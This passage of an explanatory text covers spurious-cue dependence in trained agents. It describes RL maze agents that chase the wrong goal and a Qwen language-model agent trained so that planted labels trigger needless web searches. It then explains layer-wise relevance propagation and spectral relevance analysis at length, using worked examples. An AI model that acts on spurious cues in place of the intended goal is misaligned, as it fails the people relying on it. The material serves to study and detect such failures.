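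In another set of mazes, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. When tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent collected every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the inventory display at the top of the screen.

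Agents relied less on the end of the level and went for the coin far more often when the coin was in a random place in only 2% of training levels. This fits the argument that a small share of such levels can be enough when training comes close to the best possible reward. Reliance on location was harder to break in a maze where the cheese had always been in the upper right corner. When the researchers let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner, agents kept using location until that region was quite large. This may be because a mouse that heads for the corner still ends up near the cheese, so it loses little by doing so.

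### Needless searches by language-model agents

Yang and colleagues planted cues in the training of a more recent kind of agent, a language model that can call tools. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has seven billion parameters, on 1,000 questions, half of them factual and half mathematics problems from the DeepMath dataset. The model could search the web or run Python code, and earned a reward of 1 for a correct final answer.

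In each run, the researchers added one cue to every question of one kind. The cues carried no information about whether a question needed a tool. Some were associated with searching, such as a source label reading WEB_INDEX_742, and others with programming, such as the line that opens many Python scripts.

In a counterfactual test, the researchers gave the trained agent the same mathematics problems with and without the cue and compared how often it searched the web. When the factual questions had carried the web-index label in training, the agent's search rate on DeepMath was 22.6% with the label and 2.7% without it. On GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems that the agent had not trained on, the rate was 40.1% with the label and 0.9% without it. Training with the cue had created this dependence, since the label changed the search rate by no more than 1.4 percentage points in the original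 model and in a model trained on the same questions without cues.

Accuracy on GSM8K was 83.0% with the label and 84.4% without it, so grading only the answers would hardly have revealed the label's effect. Another cue, an instruction to put the final answer between two tags, lowered GSM8K accuracy more, from 93.4% to 81.6%, although it raised the search rate by only 9.5 points.

Code-like cues on the mathematics problems had no comparable effect. On factual questions, they raised the rate of Python calls by at most 5.2 points, compared with up to 5.3 points in models trained without any cue. The researchers then swapped the pairing, putting code-like cues on factual questions and search-like cues on mathematics problems. The table gives the range for each pairing over three cues and two test sets.

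| Kind of cue | Cue on factual questions: change in searches on mathematics | Cue on mathematics: change in Python calls on factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Search-like | +7.7 to +39.2 points | −1.2 to +2.2 points |
| Code-like | 0.0 to +3.5 points | −0.3 to +5.2 points |

Yang and colleagues infer that an agent forms a shortcut only for a tool it has learned to use well, and that the shortcut is stronger when the cue and the tool match in meaning. Over the 30 training steps, accuracy on held-out factual questions rose from about 45% to about 75%, while accuracy on DeepMath stayed between 45% and 50%.

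The evidence for the match in meaning is good. In the runs with cues on factual questions, the task and the tool were the same for both kinds of cue, but only the search-like cues had a large effect, so competence is not sufficient.

The claim that competence is necessary has weaker support. Every run with the cue on factual questions linked it to web search, and every run with the cue on mathematics linked it to Python. No run had an agent that used Python well or search badly, so the difference could come from the tools or the tasks rather than from competence. Accuracy is also an indirect measure of skill with a tool, because the agent can solve many mathematics problems without running any code.

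Another explanation is that the link between a cue and a tool may depend on how much calling the tool improves the agent's score during training. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, samples eight answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If searching makes a correct factual answer more likely, training reinforces searching on questions that carry the cue. Training would not link running code to any cue if code does not improve the answers to mathematics problems.

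The two explanations make different predictions about a task that the agent has already mastered. Under one, a new cue should have little effect, because when all eight answers are correct, none scores above the average and nothing gets reinforced. Under the other, competence enables the shortcut, so the effect should be large. Researchers could also measure the cue's effect repeatedly during training, or use mathematics problems on which code clearly helps. One run per condition on a single small model is not enough to support the broader suggestion that agents become more vulnerable as they improve.

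Yang and colleagues also varied how reliable the cue was, using the instruction about answer tags. The first column of the table shows what share of the training questions with the cue were paired with the search tool.

| Reliability of the cue | Rise in searches on DeepMath | Rise in searches on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 points | 9.5 points |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
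| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The drop between 80% and 70% looks like a threshold, but repeated runs might show a more gradual change. CoinRun agents needed far fewer exceptions. One possible reason is that 30 training steps leave little time to correct an early dependence. Another is that an agent that runs past a coin gets no reward, whereas a needless search doesn't reduce the reward if the answer is correct.

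To fix this, the researchers penalized such searches. A second language model, GPT-5 Nano, read the question and each tool call and judged whether a competent model could have answered without the tool. Each call judged unnecessary lowered the agent's reward by 0.5. In agents trained with the search-like cues and this penalty, the cues raised the search rate on mathematics by no more than 0.3 points, without a substantial loss of accuracy on mathematics.

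The penalty applied from the start of training, so it prevented the dependence rather than removing it from an agent that already had it. Searches on mathematics problems almost disappeared even without the cue, but an agent that had stopped searching altogether would produce the same figures, so it is important to check whether the agent still searches when a factual question requires it. The judge's task was also easy, because mathematics problems rarely require web search. In tasks where the need for a tool is debatable, the judge's errors would become part of the reward.

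### Cues that nobody planted

Experiments with planted cues show that training can make an agent depend on a cue that is reliable and easy to detect. They don't measure how often agents depend on cues that nobody planted, because the experimenters chose the cue, its reliability and the test. The web-index label appeared on every factual question and on no mathematics problem. Few accidental correlations are that consistent, and the effect of the answer-tag instruction disappeared at a reliability of 70%. On the other hand, an ordinary training environment contains many features that might serve as cues, and nobody has a list of them. The rate in practice could therefore be higher or lower than these experiments suggest.

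*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes another unplanted case besides Pong, in an agent that other researchers had built. The agent has to visit coloured spheres in the right order in a three-dimensional world. In training, it had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow the partner. When Shah and colleagues substituted a partner that always took a wrong order, the agent followed it and collected one penalty after another, although it could observe the penalties. Following the partner was reasonable at first, because the designers had included it for the agent to learn from, but the agent failed by continuing after the penalties began.

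Cases like these show that the problem occurs outside planted experiments, but they were found because somebody happened to look for them. The altered Atari games come closest to a survey. However, Blüml and colleagues chose the 15 variations used in the comparison with people partly because most agents did worse on them, so the share of failures among those variations is little evidence of how common the problem is. An unbiased estimate would require choosing a sample of agents and candidate cues before seeing any results, then running a counterfactual test on each agent-cue pair. It would still miss any cue that nobody had thought to include.

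## How layer-wise relevance propagation explains one decision

A counterfactual test needs a candidate cue, but nobody can list everything on a screen that an agent might have learned to use. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is one way to find candidates. It divides the output behind a trained network's decision among the input pixels, producing a *relevance map*, or heatmap, of the share LRP assigns to each pixel. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method for image classifiers. If a map of a warehouse robot's decision shows high relevance on a yellow sticker, a tester can remove the sticker in the next counterfactual test.

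### Sharing the output among the inputs

Let f(x) be the output that needs explaining, such as a classifier's score for "horse" or an agent's Q-value for "left". LRP gives each pixel p a relevance Rₚ, and the relevances have to add up to the output:

Σₚ Rₚ = f(x)

Positive relevance counts as evidence for the output and negative relevance as evidence against it.

LRP works backwards through the network one layer at a time. The output neuron starts with relevance f(x). Each neuron j then passes all its relevance to the neurons that feed it. If Rᵢ←ⱼ is the amount that goes to neuron i, then Σᵢ Rᵢ←ⱼ = Rⱼ. The relevance of each neuron below the output is the sum of what it receives from the layer above. Together these two conditions keep the total relevance the same in every layer. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, compare this to Kirchhoff's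 laws, by which the current entering each junction of a circuit equals the current leaving it.

A relevance map can add up to the network's output and still be meaningless. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) point out in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* that spreading the output evenly over all the pixels would satisfy this condition, and so would assigning all of it to the first pixel. Whether the map is meaningful depends on how each neuron divides its relevance among its inputs.

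Bach and colleagues base the division on what happened when the network computed its output. Neuron j added up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight, so input i contributed zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ to a sum zⱼ. The basic rule divides the relevance in proportion to these contributions:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

An input that supplied a third of a neuron's sum gets a third of that neuron's relevance. Many neurons also add a constant, the bias, to the sum. The bias absorbs part of the relevance unless the rule leaves it out or redistributes its share to the inputs.

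### A network worked by hand

Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output. The ReLU function leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − 0.5x₂)

Q = h₁ + h₂

If x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, then h₁ = 3, h₂ = 1 and Q = 4. The hidden neurons contributed 3 and 1 to the output, so those are their relevances.

In h₁, the inputs contributed 1 and 2 to a sum of 3. The basic rule therefore gives 1 to x₁ and 2 to x₂. In h₂, they contributed 2 and −1 to a sum of 1, so x₁ gets 2 and x₂ gets −1. Adding the two amounts for each input gives a relevance of 3 for x₁ and 1 for x₂.

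The *alpha-beta rule* treats positive and negative contributions separately, and its two parameters, α and β, add up to 1. With α = 1 and β = 0, only positive contributions count. The split of h₁'s relevance stays the same because both contributions are positive. In h₂, only x₁ made a positive contribution, so it gets all of h₂'s relevance of 1. The totals for x₁ and x₂ are now 2 each.

The table shows how five rules divide the hidden neurons' relevances of 3 and 1 between the inputs. The superscripts + and − mark the positive and negative parts of a contribution or sum, and n is the number of inputs to the neuron.

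| Rule | Share of neuron j's relevance for input i | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | zᵢⱼ / zⱼ | 3 | 1 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε × sign of zⱼ) | 1.75 | 1 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 1, β = 0 | α zᵢⱼ⁺/zⱼ⁺ + β zᵢⱼ⁻/zⱼ⁻ | 2 | 2 |
| w-squared | wᵢⱼ² / Σᵢ wᵢⱼ² | 2.44 | 1.56 |
| Flat | 1/n | 2 | 2 |

The epsilon rule deals with sums close to zero. Suppose two inputs contribute 10 and −9.9 to a neuron with a relevance of 1. The basic rule gives them relevances of 100 and −99, which add up to 1 but would dominate the map. With ε = 1, the epsilon rule gives them about 9.1 and −9. However, the relevances in the map no longer add up to the whole output. In the worked network, they add up to 2.75 instead of 4.

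The w-squared rule uses only the weights, and the flat rule ignores both weights and inputs. Applying either rule to every layer would produce a relevance map that hardly reflects the input image, but both are useful in the lowest layer.

### Where the rules come from

Bach and colleagues proposed the basic, epsilon and alpha-beta rules largely because they behaved sensibly. The 2015 paper on deep Taylor decomposition derives several of these rules in a common way, by comparing a neuron's actual inputs with a reference point at which its output would be zero. Each input accounts for a part of the neuron's output equal to its weight times its distance from the reference point. The rules differ in their reference points, as the formulas in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022) show.

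The neuron h₂ has inputs x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2. The basic rule uses the reference point (0, 0), so it assigns 2 × 1 = 2 to x₁ and −0.5 × 2 = −1 to x₂. The alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0 shrinks only the inputs that excite the neuron until its output reaches zero, which happens at (0.5, 2). It assigns 2 × 0.5 = 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂, because x₂ has not changed. The w-squared rule uses the nearest point at which the sum is zero, about (0.53, 2.12), and assigns 0.94 to x₁ and 0.06 to x₂.

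A relevance map is an implicit comparison between the agent's actual input and another input. The propagation rule determines that other input separately for each neuron, and it may not match any picture the agent could see. A tester who removes a sticker from a saved state, by contrast, chooses the other input explicitly.

The later gamma rule, which Samek and colleagues recommend for the lower layers of image networks, multiplies positive weights by 1 + γ before distributing the relevance. At γ = 0 it is the same as the basic rule, and as γ grows it approaches the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0. In the example network, γ = 1 gives relevances of 2.33 and 1.67.

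### What the rule means for a suspected cue

Suppose x₁ measures the sticker on the warehouse floor and x₂ measures the label on the parcel. For the same robot, picture and decision, the basic rule attributes 75% of the Q-value to the sticker, which would alarm the robot's owners, while the alpha-beta rule gives the sticker and the label equal relevance.

The rules disagree because the label adds 2 to the Q-value through h₁ but takes away 1 through h₂. The basic rule subtracts the negative effect from the positive one, whereas the alpha-beta rule ignores the negative effect and makes the label look more helpful than it was. Montavon and colleagues acknowledge that using a map without negative values means assuming there is no evidence against the output.

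Removing one input at a time gives a third answer. The Q-value falls from 4 to 2 without the sticker (x₁ = 0) and from 4 to 3 without the label (x₂ = 0). These losses of 2 and 1 add up to 3 rather than 4 because h₂ switches off when the sticker is removed. The Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages an input's effect over every order in which the inputs could be added, is 2.5 for the sticker and 1.5 for the label.

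These numbers measure different things, so none of them is simply the correct relevance. A tester needs to know whether the agent would act differently without the cue, and removing the cue comes closest to measuring that. A relevance map can give a tester reason to test the sticker, but the exact share of relevance on the sticker is weak evidence of how much the robot depends on it, particularly if nobody has checked whether another propagation rule gives a similar share.

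### The choices made for Atari networks

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied LRP to DQNs with three convolutional layers and two fully connected layers. Each neuron in a convolutional layer takes input from a small patch of the layer below. They started from the highest Q-value, since that determines the agent's action. They used the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0 in every layer except the lowest, where they used the w-squared rule.

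The lowest layer needs a different rule because the basic, epsilon and alpha-beta rules give black pixels no relevance. The networks take brightness as input on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, so a black pixel contributes nothing to any sum, whatever its weight. Many Atari games have a black background, and its pixels can be informative. In Breakout, for example, a gap in the wall of bricks is a group of black pixels. The w-squared and flat rules can give these pixels relevance because they don't use brightness. The paper's overview of rules lists both for the bottom layers of the Atari agents.

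Both rules make the map less precise. Each neuron in the lowest layer divides its relevance over its patch in the same pattern whether the patch contains a ball, a brick or nothing, so high relevance next to an object may come from the object itself. The derivation of the w-squared rule also fits pixels imperfectly. According to *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors on the interpretation of neural networks* (2016), the rule was meant for inputs that can take any value. In the worked network, the nearest reference point for h₁ is (−0.5, 0.5), which would require a pixel with negative brightness.

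LRP gives a relevance for each pixel in each of the four stacked frames. To draw a map, Lapuschkin and colleagues added up the relevances across the four frames, divided every value by the largest absolute value, and enlarged the result to the size of the game screen. Adding across frames hides whether the relevance came from the ball's current position or an earlier one. Because of the division, a map for a Q-value of 0.5 can look as intense as one for a Q-value of 5. Before the division, one can add the relevances of an object's pixels to get a total for the object, and the totals for all regions of the screen add up to the output.

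Other researchers choose different rules. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, a study of tissue images, used the epsilon rule in the fully connected layer and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers. A published relevance map is hard to interpret unless the researchers state which rule they used in each layer.

### Why this action and not another

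*Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) describes LRP as explaining why an output has its value instead of zero. For the classifiers that Bach and colleagues had in mind, zero is the point of greatest uncertainty, so explaining the distance from zero explains the decision. A Q-value of zero means only that the agent expects no net reward. A map of the highest Q-value therefore shows why the agent expects that much reward, but the agent chose the action because its Q-value was higher than the others, and the map doesn't directly explain that difference.

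Suppose the Q-value of 4 in the worked network belongs to turning left, and the Q-value of turning right is h₁ + 0.5h₂ = 3.5. Since h₁ adds 3 to both, the difference of 0.5 comes entirely from h₂. Applying the basic rule to this difference gives 1 to x₁ (the sticker) and −0.5 to x₂ (the label). The label therefore reduces the advantage of turning left over turning right, even though it has positive relevance for the Q-value of turning left. Removing the label would widen the gap from 0.5 to 1, and removing the sticker would close it.

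Samek and colleagues describe the same problem in a classifier. In a picture with a car and a locomotive, both contribute to the raw score for "passenger car". When they explained this score relative to the competing classes, the locomotive's relevance became negative. A tester could do the same for an agent by explaining the difference between its two highest Q-values.

A cue can also work by switching off a neuron that favours another action. Suppose the sticker switches off a neuron that would have raised the Q-value of turning right, and the robot turns left as a result. The map for turning left may not show the sticker's effect. The map for turning right may not show it either, because under the basic, epsilon and alpha-beta rules a neuron with zero output receives no relevance and so has none to pass on. A suspected cue may therefore have affected the decision even if its relevance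 is low.

### How LRP differs from gradient sensitivity

The gradient of a network's output shows how sensitive the output is to a small change in each input. Sensitivity analysis usually scores each pixel by the square of its gradient. In the example network, the Q-value rises by 3 for each unit of x₁ and by 0.5 for each unit of x₂, so the scores are 9 and 0.25. These scores do not add up to the Q-value, and they make x₁ look 36 times as important as x₂.

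Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, explain the difference between sensitivity analysis and LRP with a network that detects cars. Sensitivity analysis identifies what would make the picture more or less like a car, while LRP identifies what makes it a car. Similarly, a black patch of a game screen may have high sensitivity because a ball appearing there would greatly change the Q-value, but the basic LRP rule would give that patch no relevance. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared sensitivity and relevance maps on Breakout.

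Multiplying each gradient in the worked network by its input gives the same relevances as the basic rule, 3 × 1 = 3 and 0.5 × 2 = 1. Samek and colleagues show that this holds for every ReLU network without biases. The basic rule therefore adds no information to the gradient and the picture, and only the other rules do.

Gradients in deep networks are noisy, which is one reason to go further. When Samek and colleagues ran a classifier on successive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell, the gradient fluctuated much faster than the score for "barbell". Rules that favour positive contributions smooth out some of this noise. A DQN has only five layers, so its gradients may be less noisy than those of the much deeper networks used for photographs.

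Someone looking for spurious cues may want to know what would change the output rather than what it consists of, but a gradient predicts this reliably only for small changes. It predicts that removing x₁ would lower the Q-value by 3, but the Q-value falls by only 2 because h₂ reaches zero halfway through the removal and cannot fall further. Erasing an object from the screen is a large change, so finding its effect requires erasing the object and running the network again.

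Occlusion analysis does this for every patch of the picture, which is slow. In a comparison by Samek and colleagues on the image network VGG-16, occlusion produced 2.4 maps per second and LRP produced 204. An LRP map took about three times as long as computing the network's output once. Speed matters for agents because they make thousands of decisions in a few games.

### Selective maps for agents

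Maps made with the alpha-beta rule often highlight most of the objects on the screen. *Enhancing Explainability of Deep Reinforcement Learning through Selective Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Huber, Schiller and André, 2019) describes a method meant to produce maps that people without training in machine learning can read. In every convolutional layer except the lowest, the method passes all of a neuron's relevance to the single input that contributed most. It keeps the alpha-beta rule, with α = 1 and β = 0, for the fully connected layers and for the final step to the pixels, where choosing a single input would leave only a few isolated dots.

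The total relevance stays the same, but the ranking of the inputs can change. If the selective rule divides the hidden neurons' relevance in the worked network, x₂ gets all of h₁'s relevance of 3, and x₁ gets h₂'s relevance of 1. The basic rule gives the reverse, with 3 for x₁ and 1 for x₂.

Huber and colleagues also adapted LRP to the *dueling* DQN, which computes a Q-value from two parts. One part, S(s), estimates how good the state is. The other, A(s, a), estimates how much better or worse each action is:

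Q(s, a) = S(s) + A(s, a) − average of A over all actions

The rule divides the Q-value between the state value and the action's advantage over the average, in proportion to their sizes, and ignores either part if it is negative. For example, a state value of 3 and an advantage of 0.5 receive relevance of 3 and 0.5. The map then shows relevance from the state value in red and from the advantage in green. This partly solves the problem of explaining a single Q-value, because the green areas concern the choice of action.

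When the state value is negative, the rule can give negative relevance to the features that made the action better than average. This can happen in a game like Pong, where the agent loses points. For example, with a state value of −2 and an advantage of 0.5, the Q-value is −1.5, and the rule assigns all of it to the advantage.

The researchers compared the selective maps with ordinary ones on example screens from three Atari games. In the driving game Enduro, the ordinary map highlighted the cars and the edge of the road, while the selective map showed only the cars just ahead. In Ms. Pac-Man, the ordinary map highlighted much of the maze, and the selective map highlighted mainly the area around the player. In Space Invaders, the ordinary map highlighted most of the aliens and all the shields, while the selective map showed only the aliens at the edge of the formation, which the agent could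 hit.

From the Space Invaders map, Huber and colleagues inferred that the agent was ignoring the shields, and suggested that good play might not require them. But the ordinary map of the same decision did highlight the shields, so the inference depends on the propagation rule used. Blüml and colleagues give another reason for caution, as their DQN agents played much worse once the shields had moved by a single pixel. Those were different agents, though, and Huber's may have ignored the shields. Moving or erasing the shields in saved states would have shown whether it did.

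Selective maps can miss spurious cues. If the ball supplies 51% of the input to every neuron and a spurious cue supplies 49%, the selective rule assigns the cue no relevance. Leaving out weaker influences helps a beginner follow a game, but a tester may be looking for one of them.

### LRP for transformers

Many recent agents are language models, such as the Qwen model that learned to make needless web searches. These models are transformers, and two features of their design make LRP difficult to apply. The first is attention. For each word or word fragment in a text, an attention layer computes how much weight to give the others, then multiplies these weights by numbers that represent their content. Both the weights and the numbers depend on the input. A rule that splits a sum according to what each term contributes does not apply to their product, because when a network multiplies 2 by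 3, neither factor supplies a definite part of the 6.

The other difficulty is word order. Attention does not account for order by itself, so transformers receive separate information about each word's position. Some add this information to the input, while others use it in the attention calculation in every layer. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) shows that earlier versions of LRP lose relevance by ignoring it. For example, if a word's content contributes 3 to an output of 4 and its position contributes 1, a map that includes only the content adds up to 3 instead of 4.

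To fix this, the paper also tracks the relevance of positions. In models that use position in every attention layer, its rules add the positional relevance from each layer to the relevance of the content. When relevance has to be divided between components, the paper splits it evenly, as earlier work did. It proves that these rules preserve the total relevance, but many other divisions would too, so the even split is a convention.

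Position can be a spurious cue. For example, an agent might learn to always call the first tool in its list because the right tool usually came first in training. *Revisiting LRP* constructs a learning problem in which only position matters and proves that the earlier rules cannot explain it faithfully. The proof does not show how much ordinary language models rely on position, but a tester can check a particular agent by shuffling its list of tools.

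A tester also has to decide which output to explain. A language model scores every possible next word fragment, and one of these fragments begins a web search. Explaining that fragment's score alone has the same drawback as explaining a single Q-value, since the model searches only if the score is higher than the alternatives. It is more informative to explain the difference between the score for starting a search and the score for starting to answer directly.

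## How spectral relevance analysis groups a model's strategies

A relevance map explains one decision, and the decisions that rest on a spurious cue may be a small share of the total. If a network uses a cue in one picture out of a hundred, a tester who looks at 100 random maps has a 37% chance of missing it. *Spectral relevance analysis* (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in 2019, groups many maps by similarity so that a person can inspect a few examples from each group. Fraunhofer HHI, the German research institute that helped develop the method, presents it on its page *Spectral Relevance Analysis* as a bridge between two kinds of explanation. Methods that explain single decisions produce too many results to read, and methods that describe a whole model can only measure features that somebody already has in mind.

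### From maps to a graph

The analysis usually covers one class at a time, such as all test images labeled "horse". It starts with an LRP map for each image and shrinks the maps to a common size. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a 20 by 20 grid and added up the relevance within each cell. Reducing each map to 400 numbers makes the analysis faster and less sensitive to differences of a few pixels. Grids of 5 by 5, 10 by 10 and 50 by 50 gave similar results.

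The program then measures the distance between every pair of maps and links each map to its k nearest neighbours. Following a 2007 tutorial on spectral clustering by Ulrike von Luxburg, the researchers set k = log n, where n is the number of maps. For 1,000 maps, k is about 7. One map can be among another's k nearest neighbours without the reverse being true, so the program links two maps if either is among the other's k nearest.

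The result is a graph, a set of points joined by links. Let wᵢⱼ be 1 if maps i and j have a link and 0 otherwise, and let dᵢ be the number of links that map i has. If W is the matrix of all the wᵢⱼ and D is a matrix with the dᵢ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the *graph Laplacian* is

L = D − W

Each eigenvector of L assigns a number vᵢ to every map. When the squares of these numbers add up to 1, the corresponding eigenvalue is

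λ = Σ (vᵢ − vⱼ)², with one term for each link

An eigenvalue of zero therefore means that linked maps always have the same number. Giving every map the same number achieves this, so the smallest eigenvalue is always zero. If the graph has two parts with no link between them, each part can have its own number, so there is a second eigenvalue of zero. In general, there are as many zero eigenvalues as separate parts.

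Groups in real data are rarely completely separate, so the researchers look for a few eigenvalues close to zero followed by a jump, the *eigengap*. The number of eigenvalues before the jump suggests the number of groups. A standard clustering algorithm such as k-means then assigns each map to a group, using the map's values in the eigenvectors. An optional last step, t-SNE, draws the maps as points on a plane with similar maps close together.

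### Six maps worked by hand

Suppose a tester has six relevance maps from the warehouse robot. Each map has two cells, one for the parcel's label and one for the yellow sticker, and their relevances add up to 1. The sticker's share is 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 in maps A, B and C, and 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95 in maps D, E and F. The natural logarithm of 6 is about 1.8, so k rounds to 2. Each map's two nearest neighbours are the other two maps in its set of three, so the graph consists of two separate triangles.

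Now suppose the shares are less extreme: 0.10, 0.15 and 0.30 for A, B and C, and 0.55, 0.65 and 0.90 for D, E and F. Map D is now closer to C than to F, which adds a link between C and D. The link between D and F remains because D is still one of F's neighbours. The table gives the eigenvalues for both graphs and for a third, in which each map in one triangle is linked to a different map in the other.

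| Graph | λ₁ | λ₂ | λ₃ | λ₄ | λ₅ | λ₆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate triangles | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| One link between them | 0 | 0.44 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4.56 |
| Three links between them | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

With one link, the second eigenvalue, λ₂, is above zero but still far below the third, and the gap of 2.56 between them indicates two groups. The second eigenvector shows which maps belong to which group, assigning 0.46 to A and B, 0.26 to C, −0.26 to D, and −0.46 to E and F. The link between C and D contributes 0.27 to λ₂, and the four links that join C and D to the rest of their triangles contribute about 0.04 each, for a total of 0.44. With three links, the gap after λ₂ shrinks to 1, smaller than the gap before it, so the eigenvalues no longer indicate two groups.

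Lapuschkin and colleagues show the same effect with random numbers drawn from four bell curves centred at 2, 4, 6 and 8. With a standard deviation of 0.2, four eigenvalues are exactly zero. At 0.4 the curves overlap slightly, and the eigengap still indicates four groups. At 0.8 there is no clear gap.

An eigengap does not show how different the groups are. If the sticker's shares were 0.50, 0.51, 0.52, 0.55, 0.56 and 0.57, each map would have the same neighbours as in the first example, and the graph would again be two separate triangles, even though the robot relied on the sticker almost equally in all six decisions. Weighting the links by distance can restore this information, although it made little difference in the researchers' data.

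In practice they used a normalised Laplacian:

L_sym = D^(−1/2) L D^(−1/2)

Normalisation divides each entry of L by √(dᵢdⱼ), so that a link between maps with many links counts for less. Without this step, the eigenvalues grow with the number of links. In a group of m maps that are all linked to one another, every eigenvalue except the first is m before normalisation and m/(m − 1) after it. For a triangle, these values are 3 and 1.5, and for a group of 20 maps, 20 and 1.05. Normalisation therefore makes classes with different numbers of images comparable. The two triangles joined by one link have normalised eigenvalues of 0, 0.20, 1.17, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.63, and the largest gap still comes after the second eigenvalue.

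### Four strategies for "horse"

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to two classifiers of photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 images with 20 kinds of object. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that feeds a statistical summary of small local patterns to a linear model. The other was a deep network first trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection. Their average precision on horses was almost the same, at 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.6% for the deep network.

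The relevance maps of the Fisher vector classifier and the deep network were very different. The eigenvalues for the Fisher vector classifier jumped after the third and the fourth, and the researchers identified four groups. In one, the relevance was on the horse and rider. In another, it was on wooden hurdles and other parts of a show-jumping course. The other two, one of portrait-oriented images and one of landscape-oriented images, had high relevance on a source tag, a small copyright notice near the bottom of the picture. About a fifth of the horse images had such a tag. For the deep network, the largest gap came after the first eigenvalue, which indicates a single group.

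Counterfactual tests confirmed that the Fisher vector classifier depended on the tag. When the researchers erased the tag from a horse picture, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added it to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the classifier labelled the car a horse. Across the test images, the classifier also recognised a considerably larger share of the horses when the tag was present. The deep network's output hardly changed when they erased the tag from a horse picture.

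SpRAy recovered the tag, but the researchers already knew about it from looking through maps by hand, so this result does not show that the method can find an unknown cue.

The evidence about the hurdles is weaker. Both classifiers found more of the horses in pictures with hurdles, but they could have used either the hurdles or the horse's outline, which is often unusually tall and narrow in those pictures because the horse is shown from the front in mid-jump. The deep network's maps highlighted the horse and the rider's knees, while the Fisher vector classifier's maps highlighted the hurdle. Lapuschkin and colleagues conclude that only the Fisher vector classifier used the hurdles. Erasing the hurdles from the pictures would be a more direct test.

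### Why the method clusters maps and not images

The researchers also clustered the horse photographs themselves. The photographs grouped by the scene's layout and colours, and the eigenvalues indicated only one main group. A source tag covers very few pixels, so two photographs with the same tag can differ almost everywhere else. In a relevance map, most of the scene has relevance close to zero, so the tag stands out.

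Clustering images can work when the cue is obvious. *SAGE* (2026), a method for reducing the effect of spurious correlations, groups pictures by features from CLIP, a network trained on images and text. On Waterbirds, which has pictures of birds against land or water backgrounds, and CelebA, which has pictures of faces, the clusters matched the spurious attribute with over 90% purity. The clusters were harder to separate cleanly on MetaShift, where cats and dogs appear with four objects, such as sofas and bikes, and the animals vary widely in appearance.

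Even perfect clusters of the input images cannot show how a classifier uses them. The Fisher vector classifier and the deep network received the same horse pictures, so clustering the pictures would give the same groups for both, although only one of them relied on the tag. Relevance maps are computed for a particular model, so their clusters can differ between models.

### The borders of the aeroplane pictures

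The researchers made an unexpected discovery with the deep network. The network accepted only square pictures, so they scaled each photograph's longer side to 256 pixels, filled the empty space by repeating the edge pixels, and cut out the central 227 by 227 pixels. Many photographs of aeroplanes have plain sky at the top and bottom, so the filled space became a smooth blue band.

For the class "aeroplane", there were large gaps between several of the smallest eigenvalues of the network's relevance maps. One small cluster contained maps with high relevance along the top and bottom borders of the picture. The researchers had inspected maps from all 20 classes by hand without noticing this pattern.

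The suspected cue was tested by preparing the same pictures in other ways. Every alternative lowered the network's average output for "aeroplane" on aeroplane pictures. Borders of random noise lowered it most, and borders of a random uniform colour lowered it less. Sky-blue borders lowered it less than cropping the picture to a square did. This suggests that the network responded to smooth borders, especially blue ones.

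Noise also makes a picture unfamiliar, and cropping enlarges the object, so a lower output alone does not prove that the network used the padding. The results are more convincing for pictures without an aeroplane label, where padding with a suitable plain colour raised the output for "aeroplane", while mirrored borders, cropping and noise lowered it. The effect was stronger for about 3,800 landscape pictures, which need padding at the top and bottom, than for about 900 portrait pictures, which need it at the sides. This fits the aeroplane maps, where relevance was highest at the top and bottom.

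The padding was a secondary cue. On average, the network's relevance for aeroplanes was still concentrated on the aeroplanes themselves. Lapuschkin and colleagues nevertheless warn that a camera pointed at the sky could cause many false detections.

### Which steps remain human

Lapuschkin and colleagues write that SpRAy summarises a classifier's strategies "without any human interaction", but they also call the method semi-automated, which is more accurate. A program can compute the maps, build the graph, find the eigenvalues and assign the clusters, but a person still has to decide which images to include, how to prepare the maps, and how many clusters the eigenvalues support.

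How researchers prepare the relevance maps can determine whether a cue is visible. They often draw each map by adding up the relevance of the red, green and blue channels, which can remove the difference between the groups if the cue is a colour.

Clustering produces a set of numbered groups. Someone has to look at the maps and pictures in each group, work out what they have in common, and judge whether it is part of the task. The eigenvalues don't show that the group with the horse and rider is legitimate and the groups with the tag are spurious. The person then has to design a counterfactual test, as with the padding.

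### Ranking a thousand classes

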